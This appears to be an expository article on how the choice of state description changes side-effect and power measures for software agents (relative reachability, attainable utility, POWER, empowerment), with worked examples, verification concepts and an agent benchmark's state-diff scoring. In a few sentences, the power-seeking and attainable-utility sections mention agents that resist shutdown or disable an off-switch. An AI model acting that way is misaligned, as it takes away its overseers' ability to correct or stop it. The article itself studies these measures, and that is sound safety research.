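# What counts as a state when reachability and power are measured for software agents

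## What do reachability and power scores measure, and where do states enter?

An AI agent is a program that chooses an action, receives a response from its surroundings, and chooses again. Several formal measures score how much such an agent can affect, based on how many situations it can bring about, how many different goals it could meet, or how far its actions determine what happens next. The best known are relative reachability, attainable utility and POWER, which come from reinforcement learning (the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act from rewards), and empowerment, which comes from information theory. Computing any of these four scores requires a list of the situations that count as different. The list is obvious for a toy robot on a five-by-five grid, but for an agent that works through files, databases, web pages and other people's accounts, somebody has to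 draw it up, and two sensible people could do so differently.

### The model underneath

Most of this work uses the Markov decision process, or MDP. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) defines its MDP with five parts: a set of states S, a set of actions A, a reward function r, transition probabilities p, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. At each step the agent takes an action, and the transition probabilities give the chance of each next state. "Markov" means that those chances depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. A policy gives the probability that the agent takes each action in each state. Discounting multiplies a reward by γ for every step of delay, so with γ = 0.9 a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one.

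One example illustrates all the formulas below. An agent manages a folder that holds a single file. It can move the file to the trash, restore it, empty the trash, or wait. There are three states: the file is in the folder, in the trash, or gone. A command that doesn't apply in the current state does nothing, and no command brings back a file that is gone.

The agent may not be able to tell which state it is in, because it receives only an observation at each step. If the observation is only a listing of the folder, a file in the trash and a file that is gone look identical. Conversely, one state can produce many different observations. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2026) separates the set of observations from the set of states because a language model agent reads text, and many different sentences can describe the same state. The actions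 an agent can send and the observations it can receive make up its interface.

The three states exist because somebody decided to ignore most of the differences between the computer's possible conditions. There are vastly more than three of these conditions, and they differ in the file's exact bytes, the disk blocks it occupies, and the date the trash program recorded for it. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls the formal version of this decision a state abstraction, a function that maps each true state of the environment to an abstract one. A plainer term is state description, a rule that sorts every underlying situation into exactly one group, with each group counting as one state.

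Under the definition used in *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one state description is finer than another if any two situations that share a group under the finer one also share a group under the coarser one. Splitting "in the trash" by the date of deletion refines the example, and merging folder and trash into a single state, "recoverable", coarsens it. The ordering is partial because some descriptions don't refine each other in either direction, such as one that sorts situations by where the file is and one that sorts them by what the file contains. The coarsest description puts every situation in one state, which leaves the agent no other state to reach and nothing to control.

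Coarsening also leaves the effects of some actions unspecified. Emptying the trash destroys a file in the trash but not one in the folder, so knowing only that a file is "recoverable" doesn't determine what happens to it. The usual solution is a weighted average. *Scaling Marginalized Importance Sampling to High-Dimensional State-Spaces via State Abstraction* (2022) assigns weights that add up to one across the underlying situations in a group, and defines the merged transition probability as the weighted sum of the original ones. If the trash has weight 0.3, emptying it takes a file from "recoverable" to "gone" with probability 0.3. The paper derives the weights from how often a given policy visits each situation, so a coarse model can depend on one agent's behavior before anyone computes a score on it.

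### Reachability and relative reachability

Krakovna and colleagues were after a way to stop agents doing needless damage. An agent told to cross a room should walk around the vase, though nobody mentioned the vase. Their building block is reachability:

$$R(x;y)=\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{\,N_\pi(x;y)}\right]$$

The reachability R of state y from state x is the average of γ_r^N under the policy π that does best at getting from x to y, where γ_r is a discount factor and N is the number of steps the policy needs. R is 1 if the agent is already at y, 0 if it can never get there, and between 0 and 1 otherwise. With γ_r = 0.9, "in the trash" has reachability 0.9 from the folder and "gone" has 0.81, while the folder has reachability 0 from "gone". With γ_r = 1, speed no longer matters, and R is the highest probability of ever reaching y.

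States enter here as endpoints. The target y is a group of underlying situations, so the state description settles what counts as having arrived.

One could penalise an agent simply for making some earlier state hard to get back to, by 1 − R. Krakovna and colleagues reject this because it is blind to scale: any irreversible act earns the maximum penalty, whether the agent has broken one vase or a hundred. Their replacement is relative reachability:

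$$d_{RR}(s;b)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x\in S}\max\big(R(b;x)-R(s;x),\,0\big)$$

Here s is the current state and b is a baseline for comparison, such as the state the world would be in had the agent done nothing at its last step. The formula averages, over every state x on the list, how much harder x is to reach from s than from b, counting gains as zero. If the baseline is the file in the folder, then without discounting, trashing the file scores 0, since all three states remain within reach, and permanently deleting it scores 2/3. With γ_r = 0.9, the scores are about 0.03 and 0.63.

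The list of states now enters through the sum and the divisor |S|, as well as the endpoints inside R. Relative reachability is designed to grade damage by the share of listed states it puts out of reach, so unlike 1 − R, it reflects the scale of the damage. This can produce odd scores. Suppose the agent can break any of a hundred vases and mend none, and the state description records only which vases are whole. There are 2^100 states, and breaking one vase puts half of them out of reach, for an undiscounted score of 0.5. Breaking all hundred scores just under 1. The first vase adds about as much to the score as the other ninety-nine together, because the formula counts configurations rather than vases.

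Krakovna and colleagues knew that treating all states equally was a simplification. They suggest weighting each state, perhaps with weights learned from human feedback, since people care more about some states than others. They also say that the exact formula is intractable beyond small grids, and propose computing it over a set of representative states. With either change, whoever picks the weights or the representative states has to decide how much each state counts.

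### Attainable utility

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, start from a related worry. Designers often write down the wrong reward function and correct it later, and the correction is useless if the agent has already wrecked what the right reward function needed. Their remedy is to preserve the agent's ability to pursue other goals, whatever those turn out to be. In the form that Krakovna and colleagues use for comparison, the measure is

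$$d_{AU}(s;b)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{R}|}\sum_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\big|V_r(b)-V_r(s)\big|$$

where V_r(s) is the largest discounted total of reward r that any policy can collect starting from s. In words: for each reward function in a chosen set, work out the best the agent could do from the baseline and from the current state, take the size of the difference, and average over the set.

Suppose the set holds two reward functions. The first gives a point for every step the file spends in the folder, and the second gives a point for every step the file is gone. With γ = 0.9, the best total under the first is 10 starting with the file in the folder, 9 with it in the trash and 0 once it is gone. Under the second, the best totals are 8.1, 9 and 10. Compared with leaving the file in the folder, moving it to the trash scores 0.95 and deleting it scores 5.95.

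Turner and colleagues penalize gains in an agent's ability to pursue goals as well as losses, because an agent that disables its off-switch becomes better able to pursue almost any goal. A penalty on losses alone would not discourage this.

The divisor is now the number of reward functions instead of |S|. States remain in the domain of each r, because a reward function assigns rewards to states or to state-action pairs. If two situations share a state, no reward function in the set can rank one above the other. The list of states matters more directly when the designer has no particular goals in mind and draws the functions at random, as Turner and colleagues do, with a separate random number for every state. If the set contains one function per state, giving 1 for arriving there and 0 elsewhere, the measure is very close to relative reachability, differing only in whether gains count. It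 is harder to say whether a well-chosen set of goals avoids counting states altogether.

### POWER

Some researchers have long argued that capable agents would tend to gather resources and resist shutdown whatever their goals. Others have replied that this reads human instincts into machines. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, set out to turn the dispute into theorems, and for that they needed a definition of power. They take it to be the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, represent each goal as a reward function, and average:

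$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\ \mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big]$$

To calculate the power score of a state s, one draws a reward function R from a distribution D, finds the best discounted total obtainable from s, subtracts the reward for s itself, averages over many draws, and rescales. One subtracts the reward for s because the agent is already there and had no choice about it. One rescales because the discount weights add up to 1/(1 − γ), which grows without limit as γ approaches 1.

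A common choice of D gives every state an independent random reward, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. In the example, when γ is very close to 1, only the state where the agent finally settles matters. Once the file is gone, the agent can get only one state's reward, which averages 1/2. While the file is in the folder or the trash, the agent can still settle in whichever of three states has the highest reward, and that reward averages 3/4.

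States enter POWER through D, the distribution over reward functions. A reward function is a list of |S| numbers, one for each state. Splitting states makes this list longer, which gives the agent more draws to pick the best from and can raise the score even though the computer hasn't changed.

The distribution D can also favour particular states. If all the reward is on "gone", a deleted file gives the agent the greatest possible POWER. The 2019 paper acknowledges this, and its theorems address it by taking any D and considering every way of reassigning its rewards among the states. One state has more POWER than another "for most" distributions if at least as many of these reassignments favour the first state as favour the second. This avoids choosing D but still requires choosing the state list S, because "most" means most of the ways to reassign rewards among the states in S.

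### Empowerment

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced the measure in *Empowerment* (2005) with animals in mind. A bacterium does better with more sugar around it, a chimpanzee with higher status, and a person with more money. The researchers wanted a single quantity that underlies all three advantages and that an organism could pursue without a specific task. A 2013 survey by Salge, Glackin and Polani, also titled *Empowerment*, gives the everyday example that most people would rather own a corkscrew than not, even when they have no bottle to open.

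The proposal treats acting as sending a message. The agent's next n actions, A, are the signal sent, and what its sensors show n steps later, O, is the signal received. Empowerment is the capacity of that channel:

$$\mathfrak{E}=\max_{p(a)} I(A;O),\qquad I(A;O)=\sum_{a,o}p(a)\,p(o\mid a)\,\log_2\frac{p(o\mid a)}{p(o)}$$

The mutual information I is the average number of bits that the later observation provides about which actions the agent took. Empowerment is the maximum of I over all ways of choosing actions. When each action has one certain result, empowerment equals the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable outcomes. With noise, this formula no longer applies, and people use a standard iterative method, the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm.

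Suppose the agent in the example can see all three states and looks one step ahead. A file in the folder can stay or go to the trash, so there are two outcomes, or 1 bit. A file in the trash can stay, return or vanish, so there are three outcomes, or about 1.58 bits. Once the file is gone, empowerment is 0. Over one step, the agent therefore has more empowerment with its file in the trash than in the folder. Over two steps, its empowerment is the same in both cases.

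States enter as the set of values that the outcome O can take. If the agent sees only a folder listing, the one-step figure for the trash falls from 1.58 bits to 1, because "still in the trash" and "gone" look the same. Klyubin and colleagues ask whether turning a page with the left hand is a different act from turning it with the right, since the same page ends up visible but the reader can feel which hand moved. They go by what the agent itself perceives. For language-model agents, Song and colleagues instead define the quantity over the underlying states, so users of the measure disagree about whether O should range over observations or states.

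States can also enter empowerment at the other end of the channel. Suppose an agent has two buttons, and a setting that is on or off with equal chance swaps what they do. The agent has 1 bit of control if it can see the setting and 0 bits if it cannot, since each button is then equally likely to produce either outcome. Salge and colleagues give the general rule that empowerment computed separately for each state and then averaged is never lower than empowerment computed without telling states apart.

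Krakovna and colleagues point out that empowerment can stay the same while one state becomes unreachable and another becomes reachable, so an agent could destroy a vase, gain something unrelated, and show no change. Relative reachability tracks which states are lost, whereas empowerment in a deterministic world depends only on how many states are reachable. *Conservative Agency* objects that empowerment is too sensitive to how actions are encoded. Duplicate actions don't affect it, because a second action with the same effect adds nothing to the capacity, but the length of a step does. If the file agent gets a single "delete permanently" command, its one-step empowerment in the folder rises from 1 bit to 1.58, although it could already delete a file permanently with two commands.

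### What an agent could do and what it does

Every formula so far contains a "max", so each measures what a position allows an agent that plays it perfectly, regardless of what the agent there actually does. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, borrow an example from Polani: a footballer with the ball in front of an open goal has high potential empowerment, because they could do a lot to control where the ball goes next, but low actual empowerment, because they are going to shoot.

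*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) introduced the name effective empowerment for a quantity of the second kind. In Song and colleagues' version,

$$\mathcal{E}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{s_t}\big[\,I(a_t;s_*\mid s_t)\,\big]$$

where s_* is a state that the agent reaches a random number of steps later, with nearer steps more likely. In words: for the states the agent really visits under its policy π, how many bits do its actual choices carry, on average, about where it ends up? The maximum over ways of acting has gone. One practical attraction is that recorded behaviour is enough to estimate the quantity, while the maximum requires knowing about actions the agent never tried.

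Maximum and effective empowerment are easy to confuse. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) illustrates effective empowerment with two agents in locked rooms, where only one agent has a key, and gives that agent the higher score even if it never chooses to leave. That score is right for maximum empowerment. But if the agent never uses the key, its actions carry no information about the world outside the room, so the key adds nothing to its effective empowerment.

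The variety in an agent's actions limits how much information they can carry. An agent that always does the same thing in the same state therefore has an effective empowerment of zero, however drastic the action. For example, a program that empties the trash every time it finds a file there scores zero. Song and colleagues avoid this by collecting runs under varied goals, which give the agent reasons to act differently in the same state. The score then depends partly on which goals the evaluator assigned.

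### From penalties and motives to descriptions

The four measures were first used for purposes other than describing software agents. Two were penalties, one was a tool for proving theorems, and empowerment was a motive. Benchmarks need people to write tasks and mark the answers, and they miss whatever nobody thought to test. A measure of what an agent can bring about needs no tasks, at least in principle, so Song and colleagues propose effective empowerment as a stand-in for general capability. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, which they draw on for theory, proves that under certain conditions effective empowerment sets a lower bound on the average reward an agent earns. One condition is that rewards are spread uniformly over the states, so a different list of states means a different collection of goals.

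Other papers measure the power of people. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* uses empowerment to examine whether an assistant that helps its user takes control away from a bystander. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) scores a person by the goals they can attain. Someone who can attain any one of k goals with certainty scores log₂ k. Here a list of goals replaces the list of states, and someone has to write that list too.

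A score used to describe agents, rather than to penalize them, has to be on a scale that is comparable across systems. Krakovna and colleagues multiply relative reachability by a constant β and subtract the result from the task reward, tuning β separately for each environment. If a new state description doubled every penalty, halving β would leave the agent's behavior unchanged. Someone comparing two agents in different systems has no β to correct for such a change.

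Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, run into this difficulty, apparently without noticing. They suggest empowerment as one gauge of an agent's control over its environment, on a scale from 0 to 1, where a score below 0.33 means the agent's impact is constrained and a score of 0.67 or more means it is comprehensive. But Klyubin and colleagues measure empowerment in bits, which can exceed 1. The natural way to convert bits to this scale is to divide by the largest possible value, the logarithm of the number of outcomes on the list. An agent that can bring about three outcomes then scores 0.79 (comprehensive) if the list holds four outcomes, and 0.26 (constrained) if it holds sixty-four.

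## How far do the scores move when states are split or merged?

Splitting or merging states can change the scores enough to reverse a ranking. The made-up example below shows this with one report, two commands and fractions that a reader can check by hand.

An agent must either archive a finished report or move it to an outgoing folder. An archived report stays archived, but it carries a note that the agent can rewrite at any time. A report in the folder can't be moved back, and at the next step the agent must send it to one of three teams, which keeps it for good.

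The simplest description ignores the note and has six states: the start, the archive, the folder and one for each team. Suppose the note is a label with nine possible values, and the agent can swap any label for any other in one step. Counting each label as a separate archive state gives fourteen states, even though the computer, the agent and its commands haven't changed.

### One archive state or nine

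The first measure is relative reachability, without discounting and with the start as the baseline. The agent can reach all six states from the start. Archiving the report leaves only the archive reachable, so the agent loses 5/6 of the states. Moving the report to the folder loses only the start and the archive, or 2/6. With nine archive states, archiving still loses the same five states, which are now 5/14 of the total. Moving the report to the folder becomes the more damaging choice because it loses the start and all nine archive states, or 10/14.

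The POWER ranking reverses too. With γ close to 1 and the same uniform random rewards as in the file example, the best of n draws averages n/(n + 1). The archive therefore scores 1/2 as a single state and 9/10 when the agent can choose among nine labels. The folder leads to three teams under either description, so it stays at 3/4.

Turner and colleagues also ask how often an action is optimal when the reward function is random. The six-state description has four final states for the report, one of them in the archive, so archiving is optimal for 1/4 of reward functions. The fourteen-state description has twelve, nine of them in the archive, so the share rises to 3/4. By one of their theorems, agents maximising long-run average reward tend to end up in the larger of two sets of final states, provided the larger set contains a copy of the smaller. The theorem holds under both descriptions,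 but the larger set belongs to the teams in the six-state description and to the archive in the fourteen-state one.

We can compute attainable utility with the same random rewards, scaling the totals to lie between 0 and 1. At the start, the agent's attainable utility is the expected value of the best of four draws, which is 4/5. Archiving lowers it by 0.30 and the folder lowers it by 0.05. With nine labels, the starting value is 12/13, and the reductions are 0.02 for archiving and 0.17 for the folder.

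Empowerment here is the base-2 logarithm of the number of outcomes. It rises from 0 to 3.17 bits for the archive when its one state is split into nine, and stays at 1.58 bits for the folder.

| Measure | Archive (one state) | Folder (one archive state) | Archive (nine states) | Folder (nine archive states) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative reachability loss | 5/6 | 2/6 | 5/14 | 10/14 |
| Attainable utility loss | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
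| Expected best reward (POWER) | 1/2 | 3/4 | 9/10 | 3/4 |
| Share of reward functions favouring the option | 1/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| Empowerment, in bits | 0 | 1.58 | 3.17 | 1.58 |

Some comparisons hold under any change of description, but this one does not hold under any of the five measures, and fewer than nine labels are enough to change it. With k labels, archiving loses 5/(k + 5) of the states and the folder loses (k + 1)/(k + 5), so relative reachability ties at four labels. The other measures, including POWER and empowerment, tie at three, where relative reachability still rates archiving as more damaging, 5/8 against 4/8. The tie points differ because relative reachability counts the folder as a state that the agent keeps, whereas the other measures count only the places the report can go next.

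Here POWER is n/(n + 1) and empowerment is log₂ n, with the same n, so their agreement is not two independent pieces of evidence. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) conjectures more generally that some function of the number of states an agent can reach with certainty is a lower bound on its POWER. In a deterministic world, empowerment depends on the same number.

Effective empowerment depends on what the agent does, so it changes only if the agent uses the new distinction. When the archive is split, the one-step score rises from 0 to 3.17 bits for an agent that picks labels uniformly at random, while it stays at 0 for an agent that never changes the label. Maximum empowerment in the archive also stays at 0 bits, however many labels there are, if the evaluator distinguishes outcomes by what the agent sees and the agent can't see the label.

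Real notes have many more than nine possible values. A 100-character note written with an alphabet of 64 symbols gives the archive 600 bits of empowerment, compared with 1.58 for the folder. The archive's POWER is almost exactly 1. The relative reachability loss is practically 0 for archiving and practically 1 for the folder. An evaluator who records the note's full text would conclude that an agent that can only edit the note has far more control than one that decides which team receives the report. People disagree about whether text that nobody reads should count at all, as with an unread blog.

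This growth has no limit. Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, construct a starting point from which K courses of action lead to K separate final states, and show that empowerment there equals γ log K. If the outcomes form a continuous line, cutting it into n segments gives at least γ log n bits for every n, so the empowerment is infinite. They also prove that all these outcomes can lie arbitrarily close together. A reward that varies smoothly then hardly differs between them, so the agent gains almost nothing from being able to choose among them.

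### Splits the agent controls and splits left to chance

The scores reversed because the agent could choose the label. If the archive program instead assigns one of nine labels at random and nobody can change it, there are still fourteen states. But the agent's empowerment after archiving is 0 bits and its POWER is 1/2, the same as with a single archive state. The relative reachability losses are about 0.42 for archiving and 0.14 for the folder, so archiving remains the more damaging choice.

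The share of reward functions that favour archiving does change, falling from 1/4 to 5/36, or about 0.14. Before it archives the report, the agent can expect only the average of nine random rewards, and such averages cluster around 1/2, so they seldom exceed the highest of the three teams' rewards. Splitting the state has made it less attractive, although no options were added or removed.

Ji and colleagues counter this effect by making rewards more variable on smaller states. Their worked example has two states, each with a reward drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2. They split each state into two halves and raise the variance of each half's reward to 4. A course of action that spent a fraction p₁ of its time in the first state now spends p₁/2 in each of its halves, and likewise for the second state. Its average reward has variance 2p₁² + 2p₂² both before and after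 the split. If every reward had variance 1 before and after, the split would halve the variance of the average reward.

The rescaling works because every course of action divides its time between the halves in the same proportion. Once the agent can pick a half, the rescaling no longer cancels the split. An agent confined to the first of the original states has an expected reward of 0. If it can choose between the two halves, its expected reward is the average of the better of two draws with variance 4, about 1.13. So the correction handles splits that don't change the agent's options, but splitting by the label in the archive does change them.

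Splitting an agent's starting states has a more limited effect than splitting the outcomes. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) observes that average empowerment reaches its maximum once the agent's sensor separates the states in which its actions have different effects. Splitting the starting states further adds nothing, whereas splitting outcomes adds bits as long as the agent can choose between them.

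### Adding a clock or a complete log

Databases routinely record when a row last changed, so a literal copy of a system's contents often includes the time. Suppose the state of the archived report includes a timestamp that moves forward at every step. The agent changes the label from "draft" to "final" and back. The report now reads as it did before, but the timestamp is later, so this is a new state, and the agent can never return to an earlier one.

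The unreachability penalty, 1 minus the reachability of the baseline, is then at its maximum of 1. If the baseline is the starting state, even waiting incurs the full penalty. If the baseline is the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing, waiting incurs no penalty, but any action that leaves a trace incurs the full penalty. The agent can restore the old label, but only at a later time.

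Krakovna and colleagues met this problem in one of their test environments, a small grid with a sushi dish on a conveyor belt. The belt moves one square after every action, and a person eats the dish if it reaches the end. The agent should walk to its goal without taking the dish off the belt. With the starting state as baseline, the relative reachability and attainable utility penalties made the agent interfere with the dish. The unreachability penalty didn't, because the starting state was unreachable whatever the agent did. The penalty was therefore always 1 and had the same effect as no penalty.

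In a second environment, the agent has to push a box out of its way. It can push the box into a corner, where the box stays for good, or to the right, from where the agent can push it back. Either push puts the exact starting position out of reach, because the agent ends up on the other side of the box. The unreachability penalty is therefore 1 for both, so agents with that penalty took the shorter path and pushed the box into the corner under every baseline tested. Agents with the relative reachability or attainable utility penalty behaved nearly optimally.

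Relative reachability also works better with a timestamp, if the baseline is inaction at the same moment. Changing the label makes exactly one state unreachable, the old label at that tick. One tick later, the agent can have either label, regardless of which it chose before. The loss is 1/|S|, which shrinks as the number of ticks grows.

The effect on POWER is less obvious. If each tick has its own independent reward, the clock runs indefinitely, and γ is close to 1, then whichever of the three teams keeps the report for good earns a long series of random rewards that average 1/2. The folder's POWER falls from 3/4 to 1/2, because a permanent choice no longer selects a good reward. An agent that can change the label at every step still gets 9/10.

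Including a complete log in the state splits states more finely than including a timestamp. *Constructing Non-Markovian Decision Process via History Aggregator* (2025) formally defines the state at time t as the whole sequence of earlier states, actions and rewards. Histories of different lengths belong to separate sets, so no state can occur twice. This definition is appealing because the current state then contains everything that could affect the future.

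Treating the full history as the state, however, stops relative reachability from distinguishing harmful actions from harmless ones. Two histories that differ at one step can never become the same history, so as soon as the agent acts, it can no longer reach any history that could have followed from inaction. If the log is cut off at some length to keep the list of histories finite, the loss relative to inaction is the number of histories that could have continued from inaction, divided by the length of the list. That number doesn't depend on what the agent did, so rewording a note and wiping a disk get the same penalty.

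Measuring empowerment over logged histories nearly amounts to counting commands. An archived report has nine possible labels after two steps, or 3.17 bits, but 81 possible two-step histories, or 6.34 bits. If the log also records failed attempts, an agent with nine commands gains 3.17 bits of empowerment per step even when the system refuses every command.

### Merging states and creating false paths

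The natural response is to drop the clock, the log and anything else that seems irrelevant, and often there is no alternative because the full model is too large. *Property-driven Causal Abstractions for Markov Decision Processes* (Schmidt, Weininger and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of an electric taxi that has to deliver a passenger before its battery runs out. The model has 93 states on a 3-by-3 grid, about 8,200 on a 10-by-10 grid and about ten million on a 100-by-100 grid. Many of these states are equivalent for a given question. For instance, whether a passenger is aboard does not affect the risk of an empty battery.

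Merging states can make an outcome appear reachable when it isn't. Suppose an agent deletes a file, and the state description has a single "deleted" state for files with and without a backup. The restore command works only for files with a backup. Because both kinds of file share a state, that state has a transition to "present", and restoration can appear possible for every deleted file.

Averaging the two situations leaves permanent deletions unpenalized. If they have equal weight, the restore command succeeds with probability 1/2. A failed attempt leaves the file in the state "deleted", so the agent can try again with the same chance of success. After enough attempts success is practically certain, so the undiscounted reachability of "present" is 1. It would still be 1 if only one deleted file in a hundred had a backup. In reality, a file without a backup can't be restored however often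 the agent tries, yet an agent that destroyed such a file would get a relative reachability loss of 0.

Discounting hides part of the error. With γ_r = 0.9, the merged reachability is about 0.82 at equal weights and 0.08 when one file in a hundred has a backup. The correct values are 0.9 for a file with a backup and 0 for a file without one, so neither merged value is correct for any file.

Schmidt and colleagues prove that such averages have no general guarantee, because the merged model's value can be higher or lower than the true one. They compare two alternatives that do have a guarantee. One replaces each averaged probability with an interval from the lowest to the highest value among the original states. The other turns the model into a game in which an opponent picks the original state and the agent then picks an action. Both methods solve the model twice, once with the uncertainty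 resolved against the agent and once in its favour, and the true reachability lies between the two results.

For the deleted file, the interval runs from 0 to 1. This is too wide to help score the agent, but it shows that the merge discarded the one fact that matters. A narrow interval would show that the merge was harmless for this question. Schmidt and colleagues often found small merged models that still gave nearly optimal policies on standard test models. But their method has to analyse the full model first, and an evaluator who had the full model of a company's computer system would have less need to merge states.

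### "May" and "must" transitions

People who check software for errors met the same difficulty long ago, since even a program with a few integer variables has too many states to list. They distinguish two kinds of transition between merged states, which *Predicate Abstraction with Under-approximation Refinement* (Păsăreanu, Pelánek and Visser, 2007) defines. There is a "may" transition from merged state A to merged state B if at least one underlying situation in A leads to some situation in B, and a "must" transition if every underlying situation in A does. This distinction goes back to Larsen and Thomsen's modal transition systems, which *Labelled transition systems as a Stone space* describes.

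When deleted files with and without a backup are merged into one state, restoring a file is a "may" transition and not a "must" transition, because it works only if there is a backup. Splitting that state in two would give a "must" transition from the state with a backup and no transition from the state without one.

Following only "may" transitions produces too many paths. *Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification* (2013) notes that such a model includes everything the real system can do and possibly some spurious behaviour. Each step in a spurious path can be possible for some file, even if no file can follow the whole path. For example, a file without a backup can be deleted, and a file with a backup can be restored, but a file without a backup can't be deleted and then restored. Following only "must" transitions can leave out many possible paths, because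 these transitions include only behaviour that is guaranteed to exist.

This gives three possible answers to a reachability question instead of two. If a path of "must" transitions leads to the target, the agent can get there. If there is no path even of "may" transitions, it can't. Otherwise the description is too coarse to tell. *Multi-Valued Verification of Strategic Ability* (2023) uses a third truth value, "undetermined", for such cases. An evaluator could report "undetermined" for the deleted file, whereas an averaged model gives a precise-looking number.

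A merge can also make a tool miss real states. Păsăreanu and colleagues give a small program with one variable, x, and merge states that are at the same point in the program and have the same answer to "is x less than 2?" Their search runs the actual program, so every step it takes is real, but it doesn't continue from a state if it has already visited one with the same description. It reaches point D with x = 1, and when it later reaches D with x = 0, it stops because the two descriptions match. It therefore never finds a state that lies beyond the second one. Adding the question "is x less than 1?" separates the two and lets the search find the missing state. Their method finds such questions automatically by checking whether each step taken holds for every original state in the merged one, and splitting the merged state if it doesn't.

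### When the past starts to matter

The formulas for these scores all assume the Markov property, which merging states can destroy. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* gives a minimal example. An agent in state 1 can take action a or b, which lead to two different states that the description merges into one. Taking action a from the merged state then leads to state 3 with probability 1 if the previous action was a and probability 0 if it was b, so no single probability for this transition is correct.

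The deleted file has this structure, because whether the agent can restore it depends on whether it made a backup before deleting it, which may have been one step ago or a thousand. *Learning Markov State Abstractions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Allen, Parikh and colleagues, 2021) uses a model with four states and two actions to show that sometimes no fixed amount of memory is enough. After the agent enters the model's merged state, it can repeat one action any number of times without learning which of two underlying states it is in. To predict the effect of the other action, it must remember how it entered the merged state, however long ago that was.

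The averaging weights also depend on how an agent behaves, which can affect its score. An agent that always makes backups will seldom encounter a deleted file without one, so an evaluator who estimates the weights from its records will find that deletion is nearly always reversible. A careless agent's records on the same computer will give the opposite result. The two agents then have different reachability scores for the same commands on the same files.

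Merging states keeps the Markov property exactly when, for every action, all the situations in a merged state have the same probability of moving to each other merged state. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) calls this condition lumpability and attributes it to Kemeny and Snell's 1960 work. Merging files that have a backup with files that don't violates the condition, because the restore command affects them differently. Lumpability is sufficient for a usable model but not always necessary. *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs* (2014) shows that a merged process that isn't an MDP can sometimes be treated as one, as long as the values and policies of interest are the same, or nearly so, for everything in a merged state. This requirement is easier to meet for one task than for relative reachability, which adds up the reachability of every state on the list.

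Lumpability rules out the single "deleted" state but doesn't determine how to describe the archive. Once a report is archived, every available command leaves it there, whatever its label, so merging the nine labelled states satisfies the condition exactly, as does merging every state into one. The six-state and fourteen-state descriptions are both proper Markov decision processes with no false paths, but they rank the two options in opposite orders.

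## What counts as a distinct state in files and databases?

Nothing in the archive example settled whether two labels made two states. For stored data, computers already have rules for what counts as the same thing. A file has a path, a database row has an identifying number, and a backup program can tell whether a document has changed since yesterday. An evaluator could adopt one of these rules, but they conflict on ordinary operations, so the same action can count as a disaster under one rule and as no change under another.

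### Names, keys, contents and copies

The finest description available of stored data is the bytes on the disk. This is too fine for almost any purpose, since a database that compacts its storage rewrites its files without changing any records. People and programs usually identify stored data in one of four coarser ways.

A name, such as a file path or a table name, refers to whatever is currently stored under it. A primary key is a column, such as an order number, whose value is unique within its table, so it identifies the same row even when the other columns change. A content hash is a short code, computed from the data, that is always the same for equal data and almost always different for different data. Copies can also be counted separately, so that a file and its backup are two things even if every byte matches.

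Suppose a database holds a table called "orders" and a full copy called "orders_backup". If the hash leaves out the order number, the four rules treat some simple operations as follows.

| Operation | By table name | By primary key | By content | By number of copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rename "orders" to "orders_old" | One name gone, one new | Every row deleted, every row added | No change | No change |
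| Correct the price in order 42 | No change | One row updated | One new version, old one survives in the backup | Old version has one copy instead of two |
| Delete order 42 and re-enter it as order 977 | No change | One row deleted, one added | No change | No change |
| Delete order 42 and re-enter it as order 42 | No change | No change | No change | No change |
| Delete "orders_backup" | One name gone | Every backup row deleted | No change | Every row has one copy instead of two |

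Counting copies as well as content distinguishes more states than content alone. But descriptions by name and by content each separate states that the other merges, so the right description can't be found by moving along a single scale from coarse to fine. If "orders" is renamed, an application that looks it up by name stops working, while an auditor who wants the figures loses nothing. Deleting order 42 and re-entering it under its old number leaves every column unchanged, although a change log would show two entries.

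### Matching rows by key

Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026), in *Agent-Diff*, built a test of software agents around primary keys. It has 224 tasks on working replicas of four office services: Slack for messages, Box for files, Linear for project tracking and Google Calendar. Each replica stores its state as a database with one table per kind of thing, such as users, channels and messages. The evaluator copies the tables before and after the agent works and computes the state diff, a list of what differs. A key that appears only afterwards marks an insertion, and one that appears only beforehand marks a deletion. The updates are

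$$\Delta_{\text{mod}}=\{(x,x') : x.\text{pk}=x'.\text{pk},\ x\neq x'\}$$

where x is a row before, x′ is a row after, and pk is the primary key. Without the key, an edited row would look like one row vanishing and another appearing.

To pass a task, the agent must make every change that the task's author listed and no others. The author can solve the timestamp problem by hand by listing fields to ignore, such as the time of the last update. Two rows that differ only in an ignored field then count as the same. Any other unlisted change reduces the score for the whole task to zero. Pysklo and colleagues contrast this with an earlier test, τ-Bench, which they say checks whether the target data is correct but not whether the agent changed anything else.

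With a comparison this strict, the result can depend on the choice of key. Suppose an agent is asked to move a meeting to Tuesday, and it deletes the meeting and creates an identical one on Tuesday. If the calendar assigns a new identifier to each event, the diff shows a deletion and an insertion instead of the update the author expected, and the agent fails. That may be the right verdict, because links to the old event no longer work, but someone who only reads the calendar would see no difference.

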